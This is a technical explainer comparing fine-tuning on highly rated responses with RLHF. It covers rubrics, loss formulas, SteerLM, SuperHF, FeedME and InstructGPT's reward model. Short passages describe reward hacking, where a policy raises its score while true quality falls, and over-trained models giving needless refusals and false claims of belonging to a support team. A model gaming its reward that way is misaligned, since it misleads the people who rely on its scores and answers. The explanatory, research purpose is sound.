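# Training language models on rubric ratings: supervised fine-tuning compared with reinforcement learning from human feedback

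## Rubric ratings, rankings and the ways to train on them

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting one small piece at a time. After its first training, on huge quantities of web text, it can do little more than continue the text it receives. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a model that follows the question "What is the capital of France?" with a question about Germany. Developers therefore train the model further to give good answers, and for this they need judgments of its responses. An annotator (a person) or a grader (a language model doing the same job) may tick off requirements, give a score such as five out of seven, or pick the better of two answers. Developers can turn these judgments into training data in several different ways, and researchers disagree about which is best.

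Many of these judgments now follow a rubric, a written list of criteria, often weighted, for grading a response. Teachers used rubrics to make marking consistent long before computer scientists adopted them. *The Rules of the Game*, a survey of rubrics for language models by Liu, Jin and colleagues, attributes the recent spread of rubrics to the kind of work that models now do. A program can check a sum against the right number, but a research report has no answer key, so its grader needs some other standard.

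Two families of methods use judgments to improve a model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate given texts, such as responses that scored well. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for ChatGPT, into two parts. Developers first use people's comparisons of responses to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number representing quality. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

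### Making a response more likely

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these token probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), $T$ for the length of the response in tokens, and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. If the three tokens of a response have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the model will produce that response 18% of the time. A language model in this sense is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and in reinforcement learning it is usually called a "policy".

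SFT takes a target response and adjusts $\theta$ to raise its probability. It does so by minimising a loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum over tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The three-token response has a loss of 1.71. If training raises the middle token's probability from 0.4 to 0.6, the loss falls to 1.31 and the model produces the response 27% of the time. The same formula appears in Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the manual for part of TRL, an open-source library for training language models. When the data store prompts and responses separately, TRL by default computes the loss only on the response tokens, so the model learns to answer questions rather than write them.

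The supervised fine-tuning loss does not take a score as input. A response is either in the training set or not, and each token of a barely acceptable response gets the same weight as each token of a superb one. The loss also cannot mark a response as bad. Because probabilities sum to one, making the target more likely must make some other responses less likely, but the loss does not determine whether those are wrong answers or other right ones.

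Reinforcement learning begins with a sample. The training program draws a prompt, has the current policy write one or more responses, obtains a score for each, and shifts $\theta$ so that the high scorers become more probable and the low scorers less so. Then it samples again from the changed policy. Data of this kind are on-policy: they come from the model as it currently stands in training. In the simplest version of the update, which Lambert derives in full, a response with score $r$ moves the parameters by

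$$\Delta\theta \propto (r - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes $y$ more probable. The baseline $b$ is typically an average score, such as the average over several responses to the same prompt. Training makes responses that score above the baseline more likely and those that score below it less likely.

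SFT moves the parameters in this same direction, but it fixes the factor $(r - b)$ at 1 and uses a text chosen beforehand. Formally, the two methods differ only in where the responses come from and whether their weights can vary and turn negative.

RLHF usually adds a KL penalty to keep the policy close to the model it started from. Training then maximises the policy's average reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the starting model but leaves it less room to increase the reward. Lambert notes that developers often drop the penalty when they train models to reason on problems with checkable answers.

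### The forms a judgment can take

The smallest unit of judgment is a yes/no criterion, which can still be subjective. Lambert reproduces a rubric with ten criteria for a prompt requesting five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibit. One criterion is that the response includes exactly five artefacts, which anybody can check by counting. Another is that the language stimulates curiosity, which takes about as much personal judgment to assess as an overall mark would.

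A weighted rubric combines such criteria into one number. Liu and colleagues write $w_j$ for the weight of criterion $j$ and $c_j$ for how well the response meets it, from 0 to 1, and define the rubric score as

$$S = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

With yes/no criteria, this is the weighted share of the rubric that the response meets. It runs from 0 to 1 if all the weights are positive. Some rubrics also list pitfalls with negative weights. A response that meets every positive criterion and avoids the pitfalls then scores above 1 on this formula, so the designers of these rubrics have to normalise differently. Real rubrics can be long. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) presents a training set of 1,000 prompts with 10 to 40 criteria each, and a separate public test of 75 prompts with 1,559 expert-written criteria, about 21 per prompt.

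A rating is a label or number for one response on its own. Lambert gives a scale from 1, "incorrect or unhelpful", to 5, "correct, clear, and notably helpful". A person assigning the number may consult a rubric but weighs the criteria mentally. A language model can also be given the whole rubric and asked for a single score, which Liu and colleagues call implicit aggregation. This takes less compute than grading item by item, but it hides what each criterion contributed. A grader may also use no rubric at all. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model that judges this way, by implicit criteria, from one that applies explicit, structured criteria.

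Annotators and graders can add a few sentences justifying the mark they gave a response. These justifications can't be averaged, but a language model can train on them because they are text.

A comparison is a judgment that one of two responses to the same prompt is better. Annotators often record it on a scale, say from 1 for "A is much better" to 5 for "B is much better". This integer describes the pair, so it is not a rating of either response. Developers commonly reduce it to "better" and "worse" before they fit a reward model. A ranking orders several responses from best to worst, and a ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons. According to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023), the earliest RLHF work on language models had people choose from batches of four responses, and later projects moved to pairs.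 Relative judgments have stayed the norm in RLHF, and ratings are often kept only as supplementary information.

### Four responses to one prompt

Suppose a user asks why ice floats on water. The rubric has three yes/no criteria: the response is correct (weight 3), complete, meaning it covers both the density of ice and its cause (weight 2), and short (weight 1). Response A explains in two sentences that water expands as it freezes into an open crystal structure, which makes ice less dense than liquid water. Response B gives the same explanation over five paragraphs. Response C states only that ice is less dense. Response D is brief and covers both points, but wrongly attributes the low density to trapped air bubbles. An annotator also rates each response out of 7 and ranks all four.

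| Response | Correct (3) | Complete (2) | Short (1) | Rubric score | Rating out of 7 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | 1.00 | 7 | 1 |
| B | yes | yes | no | 0.83 | 5 | 2 |
| C | yes | no | yes | 0.67 | 5 | 3 |
| D | no | yes | yes | 0.50 | 2 | 4 |

The ranking separates B from C, which have the same rating. But it puts C and D one place apart, just like B and C, although the annotator rated C and D three points apart. The rubric score gives both an order and distances, but the distances depend on weights that somebody set before reading any response. It gives D half marks despite its false explanation, while the annotator rated D near the bottom of the scale.

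Such differences between reasonable grading methods can change what a model learns. Suppose the four responses are one batch of samples in reinforcement learning, with the batch average as the baseline. The rubric scores average 0.75, so training on them makes C, a correct but thin answer that scored 0.67, less likely, while the ratings average 4.75, so training on them makes C, which was rated 5, more likely.

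### What each method takes in

The methods also differ in the shape of their data. A record is one row of a training set.

| Method | One record | A record from the ice example | What the training produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on rated responses | prompt, target text | question, A | a responder |
| Comparison reward model | prompt, better response, worse response | question, B, C | a scorer for later reinforcement learning |
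| Regression model or trained evaluator | prompt, response, number (for an evaluator, often a justification too) | question, D, 2 | a scorer |
| Reinforcement learning on rubric scores | prompt, rubric | question, three weighted criteria | a responder |

A regression model outputs a number directly and is trained to bring that number close to the annotator's rating. A trained evaluator is a language model that writes its judgment in words and numbers.

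The ice example yields a different amount of data for each row. SFT gets one record if the developer keeps only the top response, or three with a cut-off at 5. The ranking gives six comparisons, and an evaluator can use all four ratings. Reinforcement learning on rubric scores gets one record, which doesn't need responses A, B, C and D because the policy writes its own during training. *Rubricon* (2026), a paper on generating rubrics automatically, trained models on 1,204 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations, with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite grading the responses as the policy produced them. RLHF needs two datasets, one of comparisons for the reward model and one of bare prompts for reinforcement learning. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model that established this approach, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts in the first and 31,000 in the second, by Lambert's account.

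Standard software has no built-in format for ratings. Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types* lists six types of dataset for the TRL library. They include prompts with a target text, prompts with a better and a worse response, prompts alone, and single responses with a true-or-false label, but none has a field for a score out of seven. A developer with ratings can write custom code or convert them. One conversion applies a cut-off and keeps only true or false, so a 7 and a 5 may get the same label. Another, which Lambert describes, pairs the highest-rated response with a randomly chosen lower-rated one and discards the size of the gap between their ratings.

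Conversion usually works only from comparisons to SFT records. The developer deletes the worse response and uses the better one as the target, and Hugging Face provides a few lines of code for this. It provides none for the reverse, because a good response on its own doesn't include the worse response it was compared with. A team that stores only its best responses has therefore ruled out some of the methods in the table.

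### Two meanings of fine-tuning on evaluations

"Fine-tuning on labelled evaluations" can refer to training either of two models. A developer may train the responder, the model users interact with, on responses that earned good evaluations. A training example is then the ice question with response A as the target text, and the developer uses the evaluation only to select A for the dataset. Or the developer may train an evaluator to produce the evaluations. The input is then the question and a response, and the target text is the verdict, which for D might be a sentence on the air bubbles followed by the number 2.

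Both the responder and the evaluator can be trained with the SFT loss given above, using different target text for $y$, but they need different data. Bad responses are useless as targets for the responder, while the evaluator needs to see them because a model trained only on responses rated 7 would learn to always write 7. Discussions of whether "SFT on ratings" works often confuse the two, but the survey by Liu and colleagues treats them separately, as policy model training and reward model training.

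### Four positions and three questions

These choices lead to four positions. The simplest is to fine-tune the responder on highly rated responses and do nothing more. The classic RLHF position is to collect rankings, fit a reward model to them and train against it with reinforcement learning. A third is to use the ratings and justifications to train an evaluator, which can then grade any number of new responses. The most recent is to use rubric scores directly as the reward, without a reward model fitted to people's comparisons. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), another survey, divides training with rubrics similarly, into reward modelling, online reinforcement learning and offline supervised training. Developers can combine these methods. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, built its reasoning model R1 with a round of reinforcement learning, then SFT on roughly 800,000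 filtered samples, then more reinforcement learning. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which step produces the improvement and which a team with limited money could drop.

The supporters disagree on three questions. The first is whether ratings or comparisons measure quality better, and so which to ask annotators for. The second is whether reinforcement learning adds anything to fine-tuning on rated responses, given that the two updates look similar on paper and reinforcement learning requires much more machinery. The third is how much harm results from optimising a score too hard. Every score is a stand-in for quality, and with enough optimisation a policy can raise its score while true quality stalls or falls, which researchers call over-optimisation or reward hacking. The ice rubric leaves room for this because a policy that never gets an explanation right can still get half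 marks by being complete and brief.

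## The case for fine-tuning on highly rated responses

The simplest way to train on ratings is to collect responses, keep the highly rated ones and train the model to imitate them. Supporters favor this approach mostly for practical reasons. The dataset is complete before training begins, so a team can read every target text and delete the bad ones. In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses during training, so nobody can check them in advance, and a grader or reward model has to score them throughout.

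Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) add in *SteerLM* that generating text during training is slow, and they attribute RLHF's limited public adoption to its complexity. They consider their own method simple, though they trained with 128 data-centre processors from NVIDIA, the chip company where they work.

Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, compared the stability of RLHF and their own supervised method by training models of about 7 billion parameters with many combinations of settings, such as the learning rate. With RLHF, 37% of the runs diverged, meaning the loss grew out of control, while the supervised runs stayed stable. The reward rose over training in 15% of the RLHF runs and 85.4% of the supervised ones. But once they had found good settings for each method, the two gave about equally consistent results across 20 random seeds. The advantage of the supervised method was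 that good settings were easy to find, whereas the search for RLHF settings took the team "many months and hundreds of training runs".

### From ratings to training targets

The four responses on why ice floats illustrate each conversion. Response A has a rating of 7 and a rubric score of 1.00, B has 5 and 0.83, C has 5 and 0.67, and D, which gives a false explanation, has 2 and 0.50.

Threshold filtering keeps every response at or above a cut-off. A threshold of 7 keeps only A, and a threshold of 5 keeps A, B and C and treats them equally. Best-of-n selection has the model write $n$ responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, which is again A.

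The two filters differ on harder prompts. Suppose someone asks why ice is slippery, and the four responses get ratings of 4, 3, 3 and 2. A threshold of 7 removes the prompt from the dataset, while best-of-four keeps the response rated 4. Over thousands of prompts, the threshold produces a dataset of excellent answers to easy questions. Best-of-n covers the hard questions too, but some of its targets are mediocre.

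Using a threshold also requires a score of 7 to mean the same thing for every prompt. Human ratings meet this condition only roughly, because some annotators are stricter than others. Scores from a reward model fitted to comparisons may not meet it at all. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) explains that such a model learns only from differences between responses to the same prompt. Adding any amount $f(x)$ to the reward of every response to prompt $x$ leaves those differences unchanged, so the comparisons cannot determine $f(x)$. A response with a reward of 4 on one prompt may therefore be worse than a response with a reward of 2 on another, and a single cut-off could keep every response to the first prompt and none to the second.

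The usual remedy is to compare each response only with others to the same prompt. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) trained a model to summarise Reddit posts by sorting its summaries into five quality bands. They found it crucial to draw the bands separately for each post instead of across the whole dataset.

Score-weighted SFT keeps all four responses but gives the better ones more influence. Each response's loss gets a weight that grows exponentially with its score:

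$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i w_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x), \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(S_i/\beta)}{\sum_j \exp(S_j/\beta)}$$

With $\beta = 0.25$, the rubric scores give A a share of 0.52, B 0.27, C 0.14 and D 0.07. A smaller $\beta$ gives the best response more weight. At 0.05, A's share is 0.96 and the method is close to best-of-n. At 1, the shares range from 0.32 to 0.19 and the method is close to plain SFT on all the responses. Normalising the weights within each prompt cancels out an unknown offset $f(x)$.

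The exponential comes from the theory of RLHF. As Mukobi and colleagues explain, the best policy for RLHF with a KL penalty has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $r$ the reward, $\beta$ the strength of the penalty and $Z$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. If a team samples many responses from $\pi_0$ and weights each by $\exp(r/\beta)$, the weighted sample follows the distribution $\pi^*$. SFT on that sample therefore has the same target policy as RLHF.

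In practice, SFT and RLHF can still produce different models. SFT minimises the divergence of the model from $\pi^*$ averaged over samples from $\pi^*$, which pushes the model to cover every kind of response in the data. RLHF averages over the model's own samples, so the model can concentrate on one kind of good response. The equivalence also assumes a very large sample. If the starting model writes a particular explanation once in ten thousand attempts, a sample of four responses per prompt will almost never include it, and weighting can't teach a response that isn't in the sample.

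The fourth conversion, score conditioning, puts the rating into the prompt. The training record for A is the ice question plus the label "rating: 7", with A as the target. The records for B and C pair the same question with "rating: 5", and the record for D pairs it with "rating: 2". After training, the developer adds "rating: 7" to every user's question.

| Conversion | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
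| Threshold of 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold of 5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Best of four | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighting, $\beta = 0.25$ | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Score conditioning | target for "7" | target for "5" | target for "5" | target for "2" |

No share in the table is negative. Even in the weighted version, 7% of the training goes toward making the story about trapped air bubbles more likely.

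### OpenAI's FeedME

The best-known commercial use of threshold filtering was in OpenAI's InstructGPT models, which in January 2022 became the default for developers who used its language models. The use of filtering went almost unnoticed at first. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) presented RLHF as the core technique and mentioned in a footnote that the deployed versions were trained on the same human feedback data by "a similar but slightly different training method".

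OpenAI later named the method FeedME in an index of its models for researchers. According to the index entry, which *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces, OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that labellers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. In the ice example, FeedME would train on response A and on any answer that a labeller wrote from scratch.

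Rated samples make the dataset easier to enlarge, since a labeller can usually judge an explanation faster than write one. A person has also read each sample before the model trains on it, which is the strongest form of the argument from auditing.

FeedME shows that a leading developer once found filtered fine-tuning good enough for a product with many paying users. It's weaker evidence that reinforcement learning was unnecessary. OpenAI's entry does not identify the models that wrote the samples, and if some of them had gone through RLHF, fine-tuning on their samples would have passed on part of RLHF's effect. OpenAI also trained its next model, text-davinci-003, with reinforcement learning against a reward model, as Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* explained when the model was released in November 2022.

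Researchers have since used the name for a looser filter. Mukobi and colleagues trained their "FeedME" model on the preferred response from each of 49,516 pairs, with no minimum rating. A response can be preferred only because the other one is worse. If an annotator compared C with D, the thin answer C would become a training target.

A developer can check whether a filter selects anything useful by training a second model on the examples the filter rejects. *FeedEval* (2026) applies this test to automated feedback on student essays. Its evaluators sort the feedback into high and low quality. *FeedEval* trains one model on each group, then compares the scores of essays revised using each model's feedback. With ratings out of seven, a developer could train the second model on responses rated 5 and see whether users notice the difference.

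### Repeating the sample and the filter

A fixed dataset becomes dated as the model improves. Once the model reliably writes answers like A, more training on A has little to teach it, although its best new samples might be better than A. SuperHF, the supervised method that Mukobi and colleagues propose, deals with this by filtering again at every step:

1. The current model writes a batch of responses to a prompt, for example 16.
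2. A reward model, fitted beforehand to human comparisons, scores them.
3. The program keeps the top response and discards the rest.
4. The model takes one training step towards the kept response, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model.
5. The changed model writes the next batch.

The loss adds two KL divergences:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = D_{\text{KL}}(\tilde{\pi} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

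The distribution $\tilde{\pi}$ consists of the responses that passed the filter, so minimising the first term is ordinary SFT on them. The second term grows when the new model gives low probability to text that the starting model is likely to generate.

The experiments show that the second term is necessary. Without it, the model reached the highest rewards but gave nearly the same answer to different questions. Over-trained models typically produced apologetic refusals, false claims to belong to a technology company's support team, and irrelevant platitudes at the end of each answer. With $\beta$ at 0.35, the reward levelled off slightly lower, but the responses stayed almost as varied as those of the starting model. When training started from a model that had already learned to follow instructions, a wider range of $\beta$ gave both high reward and varied answers.

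SuperHF keeps the simple loss but lacks the other advantages that supporters of SFT claim. It needs a reward model at every step, and nobody can read its targets beforehand because the model generates them during training. In the first implementation, it took about six times as long to train as RLHF, though Mukobi and colleagues had not optimized it for speed and point out that RLHF needs many more trial runs. The method is also close to reinforcement learning, since both sample from the current policy and reward the better responses. The main difference is that SuperHF gives the best response a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0, so it never directly lowers the probability of a bad response.

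### Learning from the rejected responses

The standard objection to filtering is that it discards the information in bad responses. For example, a rating threshold of 7 removes response D from the ice dataset, so the data no longer shows that trapped air is the wrong explanation.

One answer is to repair the bad responses. *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022) trains a second model, a "reply corrector", to rewrite a chatbot's poor replies using people's comments on them. The corrected replies become SFT targets. For D, the annotator's remark about the air bubbles would lead the corrector to replace them with the crystal structure. The quality of the corrector matters. The chatbot scored 16.7 on word overlap with reference replies when the corrector was trained for the job, and 14.2 when it was a general model that had only received instructions.

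Score conditioning trains on bad responses unchanged. D is labeled as a poor answer, so it can help the model distinguish poor answers from good ones without teaching it to give users similar answers. SteerLM, developed by Dong and colleagues, applies this idea in four steps.

The first step is to train an attribute predictor. Dong and colleagues used Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and rated. They chose seven ratings per response, including quality, helpfulness, toxicity and humour, and converted each to an integer from 0 to 9. They then trained a language model with the ordinary SFT loss to take a prompt and a response and output the ratings as text, such as "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9".

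In the second step, the predictor labels a larger corpus. It labelled HH-RLHF, a set of 348,600 conversations without ratings of this kind, and replaced the volunteers' ratings in Open Assistant with its own. The predictor applies one standard throughout, while a strict and a lenient volunteer may give the same answer different marks.

The third step is SFT on the labelled corpus with the labels in the prompt. Writing $a$ for the labels, the loss is

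$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid a, x, y_{<t})$$

This differs from the plain SFT loss only by the extra $a$. Training is entirely offline, so the model generates nothing during training.

In the optional fourth step, the trained model writes new responses to the training prompts with quality set to 9, the predictor rates them, and the model trains again on the responses and their predicted ratings. When using the model, the developer sets quality and helpfulness to 9 and everything else to 0.

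To test how much each part contributed, Dong and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to 80 prompts and expressed the total as a percentage of ChatGPT 3.5's score. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above.

| Version | Score relative to ChatGPT 3.5 |
|---|---|
| SFT on all of Open Assistant, no labels | 79.7% |
| with the volunteers' ratings as labels | 96.2% |
| with only the 3,400 best-rated samples | 98.1% |
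| with the predictor's ratings as labels | 102.7% |
| with the HH-RLHF conversations and a small set about the model's identity | 103.7% |
| with the model's own high-quality samples | 104.2% |

The labels account for most of the improvement, adding 16.5 points on the same data. But the comparison is with SFT on all responses, good and bad, which no supporter of filtering recommends. The third row counts against the claim that bad responses are valuable, because cutting the data to the best 3,400 samples raised the score even when the labels were present. Guanaco 65B, a larger model trained only on the top-rated reply at each point in the Open Assistant conversations, reached 102.4%. The grading is also open to doubt, because GPT-4 tends to favour long answers and the finished SteerLM model's responses averaged 1,906 characters, against 1,193 for ChatGPT 3.5.

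Later results suggest that labels help most when the quality of the training responses varies. Wang and colleagues compared plain and label-conditioned fine-tuning on two datasets using MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10. On Open Assistant, where quality varies widely, labels raised the score from 6.75 to 7.44. On a dataset written mostly by strong language models, they raised it from 7.96 to 8.17. If a team has already filtered its data well, most of the remaining responses deserve the same label, so labeling them adds little information.

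In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) simplified SteerLM by dropping its fourth step, which gained little. They also replaced the text-generating rating predictor with a regression model, which worked better. They also favor ratings because rating each response on its own takes work proportional to the number of responses, whereas comparing every pair takes work that grows with the square of that number.

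Conditioning also lets users change the model's behaviour after training. With filtered SFT, the strength of the effect is fixed once training ends. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of a desired emotion or personality, and had to vary the number of training steps to make the effect stronger or weaker. A SteerLM user can instead edit a number in the prompt. This also lets a malicious user request toxic text, so Dong and colleagues suggest that developers expose only some of the attributes.

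### Making the output match the label

The SteerLM loss does not measure whether a response generated with the label 7 would be rated 7. The model learns to use the label as far as it helps predict the training text, so the label may have only a weak effect on the model's responses.

Dong and colleagues tested the toxicity label on 100 conversations in which people had tried to provoke offensive replies. They set the label to different values and had an automatic classifier score the model's replies from 0 to 1. The average score rose from 0.063 with the label at 0 to 0.104 with the label at 9, so even the maximum setting produced text that was on average only slightly toxic. The humour label had a more abrupt effect. When asked for a joke, the model told one with the label at 9 but said it didn't know any with the label at 6 or below.

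SteerLM 2.0, which Wang and colleagues introduced to correct this fault, first defines what a model that respected its labels would do. Let $P(y \mid x)$ be the probability that an ordinary model writes response $y$, and $P(a \mid x, y)$ the probability that the attribute predictor gives that response the ratings $a$. Bayes' rule then gives the correct distribution of responses for a requested rating:

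$$P(y \mid a, x) = \frac{P(a \mid x, y)\, P(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y'} P(a \mid x, y')\, P(y' \mid x)}$$

Suppose an ordinary model could write only the four ice responses, with probabilities of 10% for A, 40% for B, 30% for C and 20% for D, and the predictor gives them a 90%, 20%, 10% and 0% chance of a 7, respectively. Multiplying the two probabilities for each response and rescaling the results to total 100% gives a target of 45% for A, 40% for B, 15% for C and 0% for D. If the original SteerLM model writes D 10% of the time when the label is 7, it doesn't match the target, and further training should remove D. The target still leaves B at 40%, because the ordinary model often writes B and B has some chance of a 7.

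The predictor in this version outputs one number per attribute, which Wang and colleagues convert into a probability for each rating. They use a Beta distribution, a bell-like curve on a bounded range, whose width they matched to their rating data. A prediction of 3 on their scale of 0 to 4 becomes a curve centred on 3 with a standard deviation of about 0.35.

A real model has far too many possible responses for the sum in Bayes' rule, so SteerLM 2.0 approximates the target. It trains a model $Q_\theta(y \mid a, x)$ to minimise the KL divergence from $P(y \mid a, x)$, using ten responses per prompt from the original SteerLM model $Q'$. Each response gets the weight

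$$w_i = \frac{P(a \mid x, y_i)\, P(y_i \mid x)}{Q'(y_i \mid a, x)}$$

which is high when the target distribution contains the response more often than $Q'$ writes it. The program rescales the weights to sum to one, calls them $w'_i$, and moves the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta \propto \sum_i (w'_i - b'_i)\, \nabla_\theta \log Q_\theta(y_i \mid a, x)$$

The baseline $b'_i$ measures how likely the model in training is to write each response compared with $Q'$, and is also rescaled to sum to one. At the start the two models are identical, so every $b'_i$ is one tenth. Responses with more than a tenth of the total weight become more likely, and the others become less likely. After a full round, the improved model can write the responses for the next one.

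This update has the same form as the reinforcement learning update, since both multiply the same gradient by a weight minus a baseline. SteerLM 2.0 can therefore directly lower the probability of bad responses, which filtering and positive weighting cannot do. But it needs a scoring model, a second language model to supply $P(y \mid x)$, and new samples for every round, so it loses most of the simplicity that was the original argument for fine-tuning.

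The measured benefit was small. Two rounds raised the MT-Bench score from 8.17 to 8.28. Scores on two other tests of helpfulness fell, from 31.1 to 29.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 39.3 to 39.1 on Arena Hard, both within the margin of error. Wang and colleagues also used MT-Bench to decide which saved version of a model to keep, so the only gain was on the test used for selection. None of these benchmarks directly measures whether responses match the requested ratings, which was the method's aim.

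The wording of the labels can matter as much as the loss function. Abadal Lloret and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small older model, to avoid toxic text by sorting its outputs into five bands of toxicity and conditioning the model on each band's label. When the labels were new symbols, the most toxic of 25 continuations had an average toxicity score of 0.148. When the labels were phrases such as "slightly toxic" and "nontoxic", the average was 0.082. The model had already learned something about these words in its earlier training.

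When GPT-3.5 wrote unrestricted comments on each summary in place of the five fixed labels, the resulting model did no better than the one it started from, winning 51% of comparisons. This may well be because a fixed label recurs thousands of times in the training set, while a free comment may appear only once, and the developer has no single comment that reliably means "excellent". Written justifications are therefore hard to use as labels for conditioning, even though a model can read them.

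Text elsewhere in the prompt can also weaken a label. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanism using the example of a model trained on both Wikipedia and Reddit. To predict the next word, the model has to infer from the preceding text which source it's reading. Its prediction is an average of what would come next on each site, weighted by how likely each source seems. Whoever writes the preceding text controls those weights, so a few sentences in the style of Reddit can shift the model into writing like Reddit. Similarly, if a conversation already contains several careless answers, they are evidence that the next one will be careless too, even if the prompt labels it as high quality.

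Castillo and colleagues respond by moving the labels out of the text. Their model has a separate component that processes a list of desired and undesired features, and the part that generates text has read-only access to it. The 3-billion-parameter version followed its labels more strongly than comparable open models followed prompts, and it resisted adversarial prompts that worked on those models. But the component has to be present from the first stage of training, on general text, so a team with a finished model and a set of ratings cannot add it by fine-tuning alone.

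## The case for rankings, a reward model and reinforcement learning

Supporters of RLHF argue that people find it easier to pick the better of two responses than to give either one a number. A reward model trained on these choices can score responses that no annotator has read, so a fixed amount of human work can guide training on as many new responses as the developer has the compute to generate. Because the policy generates these responses itself, it gets feedback on its own mistakes, and training can make bad responses less likely as well as good ones more likely.

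Comparisons also remain useful when annotators can no longer write better answers than the model. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta reached this point with its family of open chat models. After collecting 27,540 demonstrations for SFT, Meta's researchers compared handwritten answers with the fine-tuned model's on 180 examples and found that the model's were often as good. They then stopped commissioning demonstrations and put more annotation effort into comparisons.

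### InstructGPT's three datasets

OpenAI's InstructGPT is the best-known early example of the full pipeline. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 in three stages, with about 40 contractors as annotators.

| Stage | Training prompts | What annotators supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | about 13,000 | a written answer to each prompt | a model that follows instructions |
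| Reward model | about 33,000 | a ranking of 4 to 9 responses to each prompt | a scorer |
| Reinforcement learning | about 31,000 | nothing | the final policy |

The last stage needed no human labels. The policy generated about 256,000 responses to its 31,000 prompts, roughly eight per prompt, and the reward model scored every one.

Annotators first rated each response to a prompt from 1 to 7 for overall quality and answered yes/no questions about it, such as whether it contained made-up facts or met a constraint in the prompt. They then ranked the responses against each other, with ties allowed. OpenAI trained the reward model on the rankings alone, leaving out the ties, and used the ratings and yes/no labels to evaluate finished models. FeedME, the filtered fine-tuning described above, relies on the same kind of ratings.

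When annotators labelled training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness first, but in the final evaluations they put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The reward model therefore learned a somewhat different standard from the one annotators used to judge the result.

A ranking of nine responses contains 36 comparisons, and each response appears in eight of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, those eight were scattered through the training run, so the reward model was updated on the same response up to eight times in a single pass through the data. It overfitted, fitting those particular responses too closely and predicting new comparisons less well. The team solved this by keeping all the comparisons for one prompt together as a single batch element. The model scores each of the nine responses once, the loss is calculated from the difference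 between the two scores in each of the 36 pairs, and the average loss is used for one update. This also saves computation, because the model doesn't have to process a response again for every comparison that includes it.

The annotators agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. To check whether the reward model had learned only the preferences of the annotators it was trained on, Ouyang and colleagues divided the annotators into five groups, then trained on four and tested on the fifth, leaving out each group in turn. The reward models predicted the choices of annotators they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the held-out group with 69.6%. The 72.4% is close to the rate at which annotators agreed with each other, so the model had little room to improve. The small drop to 69.6% shows that the preferences carried over to other contractors with the same instructions, but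 not that they carry over to users in general. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, say that reward models usually reach at best 60–75% accuracy on unseen comparisons.

### From a ranking to a reward

A reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer, which outputs one number instead of a probability for every possible next token. The training data contain only the winner and loser of each comparison, so the developer needs an assumption that connects these results to the model's numbers.

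The Bradley–Terry model provides one. It gives each response a positive strength $p$ and assumes that response $i$ beats response $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. A response of strength 3 would beat one of strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. Because a network's output can be any number, positive or negative, developers write the strength as $p = e^{r}$ and have the network output $r$, the reward. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$ then gives

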